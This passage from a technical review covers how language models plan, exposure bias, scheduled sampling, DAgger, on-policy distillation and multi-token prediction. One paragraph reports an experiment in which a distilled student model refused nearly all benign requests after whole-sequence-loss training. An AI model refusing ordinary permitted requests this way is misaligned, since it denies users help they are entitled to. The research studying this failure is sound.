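On easier questions, which tested common sense and general knowledge, a probe could often predict the final answer within the first few tokens of reasoning. Xu and colleagues argue that this early answer was a rough guess, because on almost all tasks it was right less often than the answer Qwen3-32B gave without reasoning. Answers after full reasoning were better still. If the model had already worked out a solution, the early answer should have been about as accurate as the final one.

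The early guess is still useful. Xu and colleagues had Qwen3-32B skip its reasoning whenever confidence in the guess was high enough. The model skipped reasoning on 16 percent of the common-sense questions and none of the counting problems, and average accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points.

They also used the idea of short foresight to judge whether an answer is right. If most tokens in the reasoning are easy local steps, a model's average confidence barely reflects the few steps that matter. Qwen3-32B's reasoning chains typically had more than 7,000 tokens. Averaging confidence over only the 100 least certain tokens, instead of the whole chain, separated right answers from wrong ones better. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.78, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

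All of this evidence about chains of thought comes from probes. A successful probe may find information that the model doesn't use, and a failed one may miss information stored at another position or in a form the probe can't detect. The limits on reasoning without a written chain of thought may also shift as models improve, since Wang, Low and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at it.

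### Reconciling the results

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a plan. If any readable information about a later token is enough, all the largest models in the rhyme studies plan at the line break. If the information also has to affect the later token, Gemma-3 27B still plans at the line break, but Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B do not. The strictest definition also requires the information to shape the words in between so that they lead up to the later token. The best evidence for this kind of planning comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku's couplets and Qwen-3 14B's choice of articles.

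Maar and colleagues and Hanna and Ameisen both studied couplets in Qwen3 models, but they reached different verdicts because they tested backward planning differently. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test checks whether a line makes its rhyme more likely than chance. Hanna and Ameisen's test checks whether a steered line makes the new rhyme more likely than the original line did. Suppose a model writes about the moon both with and without steering towards "-ight". Both lines could easily end in "light", so the steered line passes the first test, but it fails the second because it makes the rhyme no more likely than the original line did.

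How far ahead the model has to plan also matters. An article comes right before its noun or shortly before it, the rhyme is about eight tokens from the line break, and a final answer may be thousands of tokens from the start of the reasoning. But distance is only part of the difficulty. The rhyme sound is already in the first line, so the model only has to carry it forward, while the answer to the counting task doesn't exist until the model has done the counting.

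Tasks also differ in how much planning lowers the loss. In Hanna and Ameisen's set of descriptions, a model that predicted the article only from how common each one is would have an average loss of 0.54 nats on it. Using the noun as well would reduce this almost to zero. In a couplet, knowing that the line will end in "rabbit" makes each earlier word only slightly easier to predict, because many phrases could lead to that ending. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common cases where planning lowers the loss most. That would fit the fairly small myopia gap on ordinary text, where planning helps little with most tokens.

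They also suggest that teacher forcing weakens the pressure to plan, because a model that wrongly predicts "a" never has to find a noun that fits it. If this is right, models that train on their own output should learn to plan more. None of these studies tested that directly. Maar and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models scored higher on planning than their base versions, but instruction tuning often uses teacher forcing too, so the comparison doesn't show whether training on the model's own output made the difference.

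## Training on text the model wrote itself

Some remedies for exposure bias put the model's own tokens into the training prefix but keep a separate target for each token, so supervision stays short-sighted. Good targets are hard to find for prefixes that appear in no real text. The earliest method for language models kept the targets from the original text, and later methods get new targets from an expert or a stronger model.

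### Scheduled sampling

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, gradually replaced correct tokens in the prefix with the model's own. For each token of a training text, the method works as follows:

1. The model predicts the token from the current prefix, and the program adds the usual cross-entropy loss on the correct token.
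2. With probability *r*, the program adds the correct token to the prefix. Otherwise it adds a token sampled from the model's prediction.
3. The program moves on to the next token of the text, whatever the prefix now contains.

Training starts with *r* = 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and lowers *r* as the model improves.

In image captioning, scheduled sampling raised the BLEU overlap score from 28.8 to 30.6, and Bengio and colleagues used it to win a 2015 captioning contest. Training only on the model's own tokens from the start lowered the score to 11.2. Replacing correct tokens with random words instead of the model's own gave 29.2, so about a fifth of the gain may come from noise in the prefix rather than from practice with the model's own mistakes.

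The method is slow for transformers. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) points out that each sampled token depends on the ones before it, so the model must build the prefix one token at a time instead of processing the whole sequence in a single parallel pass, as in teacher forcing.

### Why its optimum is wrong

Suppose the training data contain only two texts, "dog barked" and "cat purred", equally often. While training on "dog barked", the program replaces "dog" with a sample, which happens to be "cat". The second target is still "barked", because it comes from the original text.

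The sampled word has no connection with the text it was put into. After a sampled "cat", the target is therefore "barked" half the time and "purred" half the time, and the same is true after a sampled "dog". If the program always replaces the first word, the model gets the lowest loss by giving both verbs a probability of 0.5 and ignoring the animal. In general, the best prediction is

$$P(\text{purred}\mid\text{cat})=r+\frac{1-r}{2}=\frac{1+r}{2}$$

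At *r* = 0.5 this is 0.75, so a model that perfectly minimizes the loss writes "cat barked" or "dog purred" a quarter of the time, although neither occurs in the data.

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, derived this result for any distribution over pairs of tokens. As *r* approaches zero, the optimum approaches a model that draws each token independently, according to how common it is at that position. Such a model may recover well from mistakes, but only because its predictions don't depend on earlier tokens. More data can't fix this, because the problem is in the objective. Under teacher forcing, by contrast, the optimum is the true distribution.

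Huszár suspected that scheduled sampling worked in practice because training stopped well before the optimum. That would also explain why the results depend so much on the schedule for *r*.

### DAgger and recoverable mistakes

Imitation learning already had a way to avoid mismatched targets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, introduced DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

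1. Train a learner on records of an expert.
2. Run the learner and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and repeat from step 2.

In the two-text example, if the learner writes "cat", the expert answers "purred". The target now fits the prefix.

Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, one of the learners satisfies

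$$\text{learner's cost}\le\text{expert's cost}+uT\varepsilon+\text{constant}$$

where *T* is the number of steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1. The error rate *ε* is that of the best available learner, measured in the situations reached during training. The recoverability term *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

If a car has drifted slightly off course, an expert can steer it back within a few steps, so *u* is small. If it has gone over a cliff, the expert can't recover, so *u* can be as large as *T* and DAgger's bound is no better than the quadratic one for behaviour cloning. On a task with 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01 percent, the quadratic bound allows an extra cost of 100. With *u* = 5, DAgger's bound allows 0.5 plus the constant.

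That comparison is somewhat too favorable to DAgger because it assumes the same error rate for both methods. DAgger's learner has to copy the expert in situations created by its own mistakes as well as in those the expert reaches, so its error rate may be higher. The number of rounds DAgger needs also grows roughly with *uT*.

### A teacher that scores every token

People can't label the millions of prefixes that a language model produces in training, but another language model can. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes text and a teacher model, usually a stronger one, scores it. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, a report from October 2025, uses the following loop:

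1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher computes the probability it would have given to each token of that answer. This takes one pass, because the text already exists.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's at every position.
4. The updated student writes new answers.

Let *Q* be the student's next-token probabilities and *P* the teacher's. The usual loss is

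$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim Q}\sum_{t}\sum_{w}Q(w\mid y_{<t})\,\ln\frac{Q(w\mid y_{<t})}{P(w\mid y_{<t})}$$

where the outer average is over texts that the student writes. Training treats these texts as fixed, so it doesn't reward the student for writing prefixes on which it happens to agree with the teacher.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, a 4-billion-parameter student model answered a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as if it were pure arithmetic. The teacher model gave low probability to tokens that began misleading phrases, but not to the wrong final answer, which followed from the reasoning before it. These token-level scores showed where the reasoning went wrong, which a single score for the final answer would not have done.

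### Forward and reverse KL divergence

The inner sum in the loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Swapping *P* and *Q* gives the forward KL divergence, which has the same formula as the error *d* in the definition of exposure bias, with the teacher in place of the true distribution. Both divergences are zero only when the student and teacher agree exactly. They differ in which mistakes they penalize most, which matters when the student is too small to match the teacher. Suppose the prefix is "The dog" and the student can represent only the two distributions in the last two rows.

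| | barked | growled | meowed | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | | |
| Narrow student | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |
| Broad student | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Forward KL favours the broad student, which covers both good verbs but writes "meowed" a third of the time, while reverse KL favours the narrow student, which nearly always writes one good verb but has lost the other. Huszár argued in 2015 that reverse KL suits models whose samples should look realistic. Reverse KL requires *P* for any text the model might write. A dataset doesn't supply this, which made the method impractical then, but a teacher model does.

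Reverse KL is a poor way to teach a model something completely new. In *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026) showed that its gradient for each token is multiplied by the student's own probability of that token, so if a token starts out very unlikely, its probability hardly changes. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student to use Python libraries released after the student was. With forward KL, or an equal mixture of forward and reverse KL, the student soon named the right function as often as the teacher did, but with reverse KL alone it learned much more slowly. This is one reason to begin with supervised fine-tuning on teacher-written text, which makes the student more likely to use the teacher's vocabulary and methods, before training the student on its own text.

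Implementations also differ in how much of the sum they compute. According to *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), the most common version scores only the token the student sampled, which takes little compute and gives the correct value on average. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4's developers used the full vocabulary instead, because single-token estimates are noisy and can make training unstable.

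### Why a loss on the whole sequence can do worse

Thinking Machines Lab found no improvement from penalizing each token for the disagreement at later tokens as well as its own. Strauss and colleagues found that this can do serious harm.

They proved this for a simple task in which a student writes A or B at each step, and only an unbroken run of As reaches the goal. The teacher nearly always writes A, but if the first step is B, it chooses at random from then on. An untrained student also chooses at random, so it matches the teacher exactly after a first B but disagrees strongly after a first A. With 15 steps and a teacher that writes B once in 10,000 times, choosing B first adds a penalty of about 9 nats but avoids about 55 nats of later disagreement.

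A loss on the whole sequence therefore pushes the student towards B. The paper's theorem covers the case where the teacher's error rate shrinks as the task gets longer. In that case, the number of updates needed to recover grows exponentially with the square of the number of steps. With a separate loss for each token, the student learns the task quickly.

The same thing happened in safety training. Strauss and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on 6,000 requests, half harmful and half benign. With the whole-sequence loss, the student refused nearly all the benign requests, although its teacher refused only 17.5 percent of them. Refusals are short and formulaic, so they contain few tokens where the student's and teacher's predictions can differ. Per-token losses moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's.

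Short-sighted supervision was an advantage here, but it isn't always. A whole-sequence loss can help a student model find a solution that is easier for it to carry out than the one the teacher is most likely to produce.

### Gains and costs

The best-known early result comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Its developers first fine-tuned small models on teacher-written answers and then had them write their own answers, which models with 32 or 235 billion parameters scored. Thinking Machines Lab reproduces the comparison with reinforcement learning on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems:

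| Training | Score, percent | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher-written answers only | 55.0 | not reported |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 17,920 |
| The same, then on-policy distillation | 74.4 | 1,800 |

The GPU hours don't include training the teacher, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning. So the table shows that when a teacher already has an ability, passing it on to a student takes less compute than having the student discover it.

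Thinking Machines Lab then raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the same problems from 60 to 70 percent in about 150 training steps. It estimated that further supervised fine-tuning would have needed 9 times as much computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and about 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them. It extrapolated both figures from 400,000 training prompts to 2 million.

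Many developers now use the method to combine specialists. They train separate copies of a model for mathematics, coding and other fields, then use these copies to teach a single student. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes this procedure, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) applies it to twelve specialists and a 250-billion-parameter student. *Beyond Passive Imitation* (2026) uses the method at an earlier stage of training, where the student continues documents for up to 512 tokens and a fixed teacher scores the continuations.

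In the most careful comparison so far, *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) combined specialists in four models with up to 8 billion parameters and tuned every method separately. On-policy distillation was about as accurate as supervised fine-tuning on the specialists' successful answers, but it used 14.8 times as many GPU hours in one setting and 23.1 times as many in another. They also reran four published comparisons. The advantage of on-policy distillation shrank in all of them when they gave the fine-tuning baseline its own learning rate and trained it only on successful teacher answers.

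In Qwen3-8B, on-policy distillation preserved performance on tasks outside the specialists' fields slightly better than fine-tuning did. Fine-tuning lowered the average score on such tasks by 2 to 3 points, while on-policy distillation changed it by less than one point.

The estimates of computation point in opposite directions because they come from different comparisons. Thinking Machines Lab measured how much more computation each method needed to reach a higher score, whereas Xie and colleagues gave both methods the same prompts and five passes through them. Their specialists and student also started from the same model, so the student's text was probably close to what the specialists would have written, leaving little drift to correct. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) likewise describes this as a comparatively easy case, in which even averaging the models' parameters recovers most of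 the gains.

A more distant teacher doesn't necessarily make on-policy distillation the better choice, though. With larger teachers, Xie and colleagues found that on-policy distillation recovered a smaller share of the teachers' gains, while fine-tuning still recovered most of them but weakened other abilities more. In *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter student learned well from a finance specialist trained with reinforcement learning, but poorly from tool-use and medical specialists trained by supervised fine-tuning.

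### When a model teaches itself

The teacher can be the same model with an advantage that the student lacks. In the version that *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes, the teacher's prompt contains extra information *c*, such as lessons from earlier attempts. The loss at each token is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,P(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\big)$$

where *x* is the prompt that both receive. Training thus moves the effect of the extra information into the student's parameters, and the student no longer needs to read it. LMSYS (2026) used self-distillation to make a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model reason more briefly without losing accuracy. The experiment needed no task reward and ran on a single machine with eight GPUs.

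Distillation from an earlier version of a model can also restore skills that later training damaged. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat data. The model's score on questions about the company rose from 18 to 36 percent, but its instruction-following score fell from 85 to 79 percent. On-policy distillation with the original model as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83 percent and the company score to 41 percent.

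Training a model on its own text can still make it worse. When Thinking Machines Lab applied ordinary supervised fine-tuning to Qwen3-32B using the model's own samples, it got worse at following instructions. The lab's explanation is that every finite batch of samples differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so the first updates change the model a little, and the samples then no longer come from the current model. A fixed teacher that scores fresh text keeps correcting this drift.

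### How much improvement theory allows

Foster and colleagues proved that if the student can represent the teacher exactly, no interactive method can improve in general on behaviour cloning with log loss. Any large gain from training on the model's own text must therefore come from special structure in the task or from an assumption that doesn't hold.

One such assumption is that the teacher makes no mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies a teacher that makes random mistakes and a student that aims to match the teacher without them. If the teacher makes a mistake at 1 percent of steps, only 0.004 percent of its 1,000-step records are free of mistakes, and the number of records needed for behaviour cloning rises by a factor of about 24,000. When the student writes the text, the number needed grows only with the square of the length, because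 a mistake in the teacher's advice affects one target and doesn't stay in the prefix.

This result assumes that the learner is given a description of the slips, and it applies to a modified form of on-policy distillation. In experiments on school mathematics problems, the modified method did much better than the alternatives when the teacher sampled its tokens at a temperature of 4, which makes them far more random than usual, but only about as well at the normal temperature of 1. The benefit is therefore probably smaller when the teacher is reliable.

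Common on-policy losses can also select the wrong student. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, give an example with two candidates. The bad one often writes a prefix that the good one continues terribly but would almost never write itself. Judged on text from the bad candidate, the good one looks worse, so training keeps the bad one. Liu and colleagues correct this by giving less weight to prefixes that a candidate would rarely write. They also found a method that gets an equally strong guarantee from teacher-written text alone, so student-written text isn't always necessary, even for reverse KL. Rohatgi and colleagues leave open whether interaction can avoid the error that grows with length in misspecified models.

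### When to choose it

On-policy distillation suits a model that becomes less accurate when continuing its own text but not when continuing correct text of the same length. If accuracy falls equally in both cases, training on the model's own prefixes is unlikely to help. The developer also needs a teacher whose token probabilities are available and remain sensible on text the teacher would not have written. Given the results of Xie and colleagues, it makes sense to tune supervised fine-tuning on good teacher answers first and use that as the baseline.

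A higher-scoring teacher doesn't always help the student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* found that the two must reason in compatible ways, and that the teacher must have abilities the student hasn't already encountered in training. Training can also be unstable. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a student learning logic puzzles improved, collapsed and then recovered to a level still below its teacher's.

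The method can't teach the student a plan that the teacher doesn't have. If the teacher assigns the same probability to every first move in a puzzle, the student learns to do the same.

Even a teacher that predicts the right move may not help much. At the first token of an answer, the prefix is just the prompt, whether the student or the teacher writes the answer. On a path-star graph, a perfect teacher would give the correct first node as the target, as the training data did under teacher forcing. GPT-2 large could not learn to choose the first node from that target alone, and on-policy distillation adds no easier intermediate steps. A teacher that writes out its search could supply those steps, but so could ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

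## Training the model to predict more than the next token

On-policy training changes the prefix that a model learns from. Another group of remedies keeps the correct prefix and changes the target, so that the loss at each position also covers tokens beyond the next one. This can take a model from guessing to nearly always finding the answer on small planning tasks, but results on general benchmarks range from gains of a few points to clear drops in score.

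### Several tokens at each position

Multi-token prediction means training a model to predict several future tokens at each position, not only the next. In the version that Fabian Gloeckle and colleagues proposed in 2024, the transformer ends in *k* output heads, which are separate components that each turn the same vector into token probabilities. The first head predicts the next token, the second predicts the token after that, and so on. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* writes the loss as

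$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\ln P_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $P_m$ is the prediction of head *m*. With *k* = 1 this is ordinary next-token prediction.

In "The dog barked twice", the position that holds "dog" now has two targets, "barked" for the first head and "twice" for the second. The prefix still comes from the training text, so this is a form of teacher forcing. But the second head has to predict "twice" without seeing "barked". So on a path-star graph, it can't find a node by looking up the single edge from the previous node.

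The extra heads don't change what a perfect model would predict. If a model knows the true probability of every next token, those probabilities already determine the token after next:

$$P(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t})=\sum_w P(w\mid x_{\le t})\,P(x_{t+2}\mid x_{\le t},w)$$

The chain-rule defence holds whether or not the model is also trained to predict later tokens, so multi-token prediction can help only by changing which imperfect model the training produces. It can also do harm, because a model of limited size has to share its capacity between predicting the next token and predicting later ones.

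Another weakness of parallel heads is that each predicts its token separately. In the tiny language whose only texts are "an owl" (probability 0.3) and "a rabbit" (0.7), two perfect heads give "an" and "owl" 0.3 each and "a" and "rabbit" 0.7 each. A program that sampled from both heads at once would write "an rabbit" or "a owl" 42 percent of the time.

DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the end of 2024, avoids this by predicting the extra tokens in sequence. Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *ECHO*, describe the design. Let $h_t^{(0)}$ be the main network's final vector at position *t*. Module *m* combines the previous vector with the next correct token and processes the result:

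$$h_t^{(m)}=\text{Layer}_m\big(F(h_t^{(m-1)},\,e(x_{t+m}))\big)$$

Here *e* turns a token into a vector and *F* merges the two vectors. The new vector predicts $x_{t+m+1}$. At "dog", the first module receives "barked" and predicts "twice", so its prediction fits the word before it. But the module can also attend to earlier text. On a path-star graph, this would in principle let it use the Clever Hans cheat again.

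### Faster generation is a separate benefit

Developers can discard the extra heads or modules after training and generate text one token at a time as usual. They can also keep them to speed up generation, by a method called speculative decoding:

1. The extra components guess the next few tokens.
2. The main model processes all the guesses in a single pass, as it does with a training text, and computes its own probabilities at each position.
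3. The program goes through the guesses from left to right and accepts or rejects each one by comparing the two sets of probabilities. At the first rejection, it draws a replacement and discards the remaining guesses.

If $a_i$ is the probability of accepting guess *i* once all earlier guesses have passed, the expected number of tokens per round is

$$1+\sum_{d=1}^{K}\prod_{i=1}^{d}a_i$$

With three guesses and acceptance rates of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, the model generates about 2.8 tokens per round on average. The speed-up is less than 2.8 times because making the guesses also takes time.

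The acceptance rule in speculative decoding keeps the distribution of texts exactly the same as in ordinary generation, so speeding up generation this way can't make a model's behaviour any less short-sighted.

Several developers have adopted multi-token prediction, but speed alone could justify the choice in each case. Besides DeepSeek-V3, *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* lists Qwen3-Next, Nemotron 3 and MiMo-V2-Flash as open models trained with it. Zhou and colleagues add GLM-5, a 2026 model that saves memory by reusing one module's parameters for all the extra tokens. DeepSeek-V3's developers used only one extra module, and according to Zhou and colleagues, the developers of an earlier MiMo model found that adding more brought no further improvement.

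### A planning task without the cheat

The best evidence that multi-token prediction improves learning comes from small planning tasks. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* trained 16-million-parameter transformers on star graphs with two arms and five nodes per path. With 500,000 training graphs, models trained to predict just one extra token reached 100 percent accuracy. Next-token models stayed at 50 percent, which is chance, at every dataset size and model size tested.

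One explanation is that the second head can't use the Clever Hans cheat. To test whether that is the full explanation, the researchers designed a task in which the cheat doesn't work for next-token training either. In their binary tree, the path branches at every intermediate node as well as at the start. Teacher forcing supplies the previous node, but two edges leave it, so the model still has to work out which one leads to the goal.

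Next-token models did better here than on star graphs, and improved with more data and parameters. Models trained to predict several tokens still did better in most settings, especially when the training set or the model was small. The researchers conclude that multi-token prediction does more than block the cheat.

That conclusion is sound, but the experiment is weaker evidence of how much harm the cheat does. Trees also differ from stars in offering choices at different distances from the goal. The last choice is trivial because the next node is the goal, and the one before it requires tracing back only one step from the goal. Frydenlund's work on the path-star task suggests that such easier versions of a problem help a lot by themselves. Next-token training may therefore have improved on trees because of the easier choices, the absence of the cheat, or both.

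The researchers also tried two harder problems. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers using arithmetic to reach a target. In 3-SAT, it has to set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause is satisfied. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Tokens predicted at each position | Countdown | 3-SAT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 60.3 | 10.4 |
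| 2 | 60.4 | 28.2 |
| 3 | 63.2 | 69.5 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 63.1 |
| 7 | 64.9 | 87.5 |

The gain on 3-SAT is very large and the gain on Countdown is modest. Neither rises steadily with the number of tokens.

### How the second head could help the first

The researchers also analysed a much simplified transformer with two attention layers on the smallest possible star graph. Suppose that the edges are 7–3, 3–9, 7–5 and 5–8, and that the prompt ends with the goal (8) and then the start (7). The path is 7 5 8, so at the end of the prompt the first head has to predict 5 and the second head 8. Training then proceeds in two stages:

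1. The second head's target, 8, always stands one place before the end of the prompt. The first attention layer can therefore lower the second head's loss by learning to look one position back.
2. The layer then does this at every position. Where the edge list has "5 8", the position that holds 8 now also contains 5.
3. The second attention layer only has to find the goal in the edge list and copy what the first layer stored there. This gives 5, the correct first step.

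With next-token training, the two layers have to learn their parts together. Before the second layer has learned anything, it averages over all positions. The gradient then pushes the first layer towards positions where the answer might be, which never include the one just before the end. From this starting point, next-token training provably weakens the pattern that the solution needs.

This is a useful explanation of how a later target can supply a missing intermediate step, but the proof relies on strong simplifications. The second head reads directly from the first layer, while in ordinary multi-token prediction all heads sit on top of the whole network. The analysis also assumes the two layers are trained one after the other. However, the researchers found a similar attention pattern in a standard eight-layer transformer on larger star graphs.

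The first step also depends on the goal always being in the same place in the prompt. A story's ending has no fixed position in the text before it, so a model probably can't learn the same way from fiction.

The length of the path also matters. In *Beyond Multi-Token Prediction*, Mahajan, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained the small transformer GPT-Mini on star graphs with longer paths. Models that predicted one extra token failed to generalize, and their accuracy fell further as the path length rose from six to eight. Models with four extra heads did not solve the longer graphs either.

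### Predicting a summary of the future

Adding a head for every future token soon becomes impractical, and nobody knows in advance which later token will matter. Mahajan and colleagues therefore use a single extra head that predicts a summary of the text that follows the next token.

The simpler summary is an unordered list of the tokens that appear in a window of upcoming text. After "The", the first head predicts "dog", and the extra head should give high scores to "barked" and "twice" and low scores to all other tokens. This method reached perfect accuracy on the star graphs where multi-token prediction had failed. The list contains nodes at every distance from the goal, so the model trains on short searches as well as long ones.

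Such a list also contains much that the model can't predict. In a second artificial task, each text consisted of several unrelated groups of tokens, and only the rest of the current group was useful to know about. The list sped up learning when texts had few groups, but not when they had more than six.

The learned summary deals with this by using a second language model that reads from right to left. The second model trains to predict each token from the text after it, so its vector should keep the parts of the future that are relevant to that token and drop the rest. The forward model's extra head learns to reproduce this vector, with the loss

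$$\big\|A(x_{\le t})-r(x_{\ge t+2})\big\|^2$$

where *A* is the head's output and *r* the vector from the backward model. The horizon is the whole remainder of the document. Since the backward model is as large as the forward one and trains for as long, the total training computation roughly doubles. Generation costs nothing extra.

Mahajan and colleagues tested this on models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens of text. The mathematics and code scores in the table are the percentage of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts.

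| Benchmark | Next token | One extra token | Learned summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 71.8 | 73.6 | 76.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 71.6 | 67.8 | 70.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 34.2 | 30.9 | 35.1 |
| HumanEval+ (code) | 47.8 | 54.1 | 54.1 |

Predicting one extra token improved results in code but worsened them in mathematics. The learned summary avoided most of that loss, but ordinary training still scored highest on GSM8K. Every method had the same data, but the comparison doesn't count the computation used by the backward model. A next-token model with twice the computation could have been larger or trained for longer, and might have matched the methods that beat it.

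The reported uncertainty may also be too small. The standard errors on the science questions are zero across three seeds, which suggests that the seeds varied only the sampling of answers from one trained model. At 3 billion parameters, the DeepSeek design did better than the learned summary on most tasks.

### Predicting the model's own next state

*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* uses a target that needs no second language model. Let $h_t$ be the transformer's final vector at position *t*. A small extra network receives $h_t$ and the correct next token and predicts $h_{t+1}$. It can repeat this for *d* steps, using its own predicted vectors together with the correct tokens. The total loss is

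$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}}+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\text{dist}\big(h_{t+i},\hat h_{t+i}\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

averaged over positions. The last term makes each predicted vector give the same token probabilities as the true one.

The extra network has no attention, which is the important difference from DeepSeek's modules. It can't look up anything in the earlier text, so whatever the next state requires must already be in $h_t$ or in the new token. The researchers prove that if both kinds of prediction are exact, $h_t$ contains everything in the prefix that is relevant to the future. This is because $h_t$ gives the probabilities of the next token, $h_t$ and that token give $h_{t+1}$, and repeating these two steps produces the whole continuation. The proof works even when *d* = 1, because each state has to support the prediction of the next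 one.

Real training only approximates this, but the results on planning tasks are strong. In the original setup of 200,000 path-star graphs, next-latent models solved nearly all test graphs of three shapes, including one with seven arms and seven nodes per path, counting the start. Multi-token prediction did not reach that accuracy on every shape. The prediction horizon in these runs was long enough to reach the goal from the start, so this result doesn't show that one-step targets are enough.

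Countdown gives better evidence on that point. Next-token models solved 33.1 percent of problems, compared with 39.2 percent for models trained to predict one extra token and 54.8 percent for next-latent models with a one-step horizon. At a horizon of eight, the latter two methods were almost equal, at 57.3 and 58.7 percent respectively.

Another experiment used turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan. All the models chose legal turns every time when they continued correct routes, so next-token accuracy on those routes did not distinguish them. The researchers then replaced 75 percent of the models' turns with random legal detours. The next-token model still completed a valid route in 85 percent of cases, compared with 95 percent for both the multi-token and next-latent models.

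Gains on ordinary text were much smaller. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, a two-step horizon raised average benchmark accuracy from 58.8 to 59.2 percent, but it also raised perplexity from 10.52 to 10.88 (0.034 nats per token), so the model became slightly worse at predicting the next token. Predicting two extra tokens raised perplexity further, to 11.00, and left the benchmark average almost unchanged.

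The method did not slow training with a one-step horizon, but training was about 10 percent slower with two steps and 44 percent slower with eight. The clearest practical benefit was faster generation. Because the small network can keep drafting beyond its training horizon, it made generation up to 3.3 times as fast, compared with at most 1.75 times for multi-token prediction with two extra tokens.

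### Longer jumps and extra thinking steps

Small mistakes can accumulate when a network predicts one state after another. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (Shi, Pearce and colleagues, 2026) addresses this compounding error by adding a coarser level. An attention module condenses the last *k* vectors into one, and a second network predicts the condensed vector *k* tokens ahead in one step, without using the tokens in between. These components and an extra output head add computation during training, but all of them are removed before the model is used.

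Shi and colleagues trained billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the next-token model solved 8.8 percent at the first attempt, the next-latent model 10.6 percent and the hierarchical model 11.3 percent. The hierarchical model's lead over the next-latent model is little more than one problem. In speculative decoding, the number of accepted guesses per round rose from 3.26 to 3.41 on code and hardly changed on web text. The coarser level made predictions several steps ahead more accurate, as intended, but its practical value is still unproven.

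*Thinking into the Future* uses a method called latent lookahead. At selected positions, the model feeds its own vectors back into its input for *τ* steps before it chooses the next token. Training compares the *τ* results with the next *τ* correct tokens. The model does better than next-token models and several alternatives on mazes, Sudoku and a test of multi-step logic.

This method takes more computation during generation than the others, because each selected position needs *τ* extra passes, run one after another. The model can use this computation to choose a token, so some of the improvement may come from it, as when a model reasons in writing, rather than from the more distant targets.

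### What happens on ordinary text

Multi-token prediction often worsens the general performance of small models. Gloeckle and colleagues found that it hurt models below roughly 3 billion parameters. In *LightMTP*, the most careful test since then, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models with about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, running each method at least three times with different random seeds.

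They also proposed a lighter method, LightMTP, which predicts the model's own vectors from a middle layer up to four positions ahead. Unlike next-latent prediction, it doesn't use the correct tokens in between, and it adds at most 1 percent more parameters. The table compares average accuracy on 22 general datasets with accuracy on Countdown. All methods except next-token prediction and the future summary used a horizon setting of four.

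| Training | General benchmarks | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Next token | 40.4 | 46.4 |
| Parallel heads, each with its own transformer layer | 39.3 | 51.4 |
| Parallel heads, linear | 39.9 | 55.8 |
| DeepSeek's sequential modules | 35.8 | 55.4 |
| Learned future summary | 40.3 | 34.9 |
| LightMTP, one target four positions ahead | 40.1 | 55.5 |

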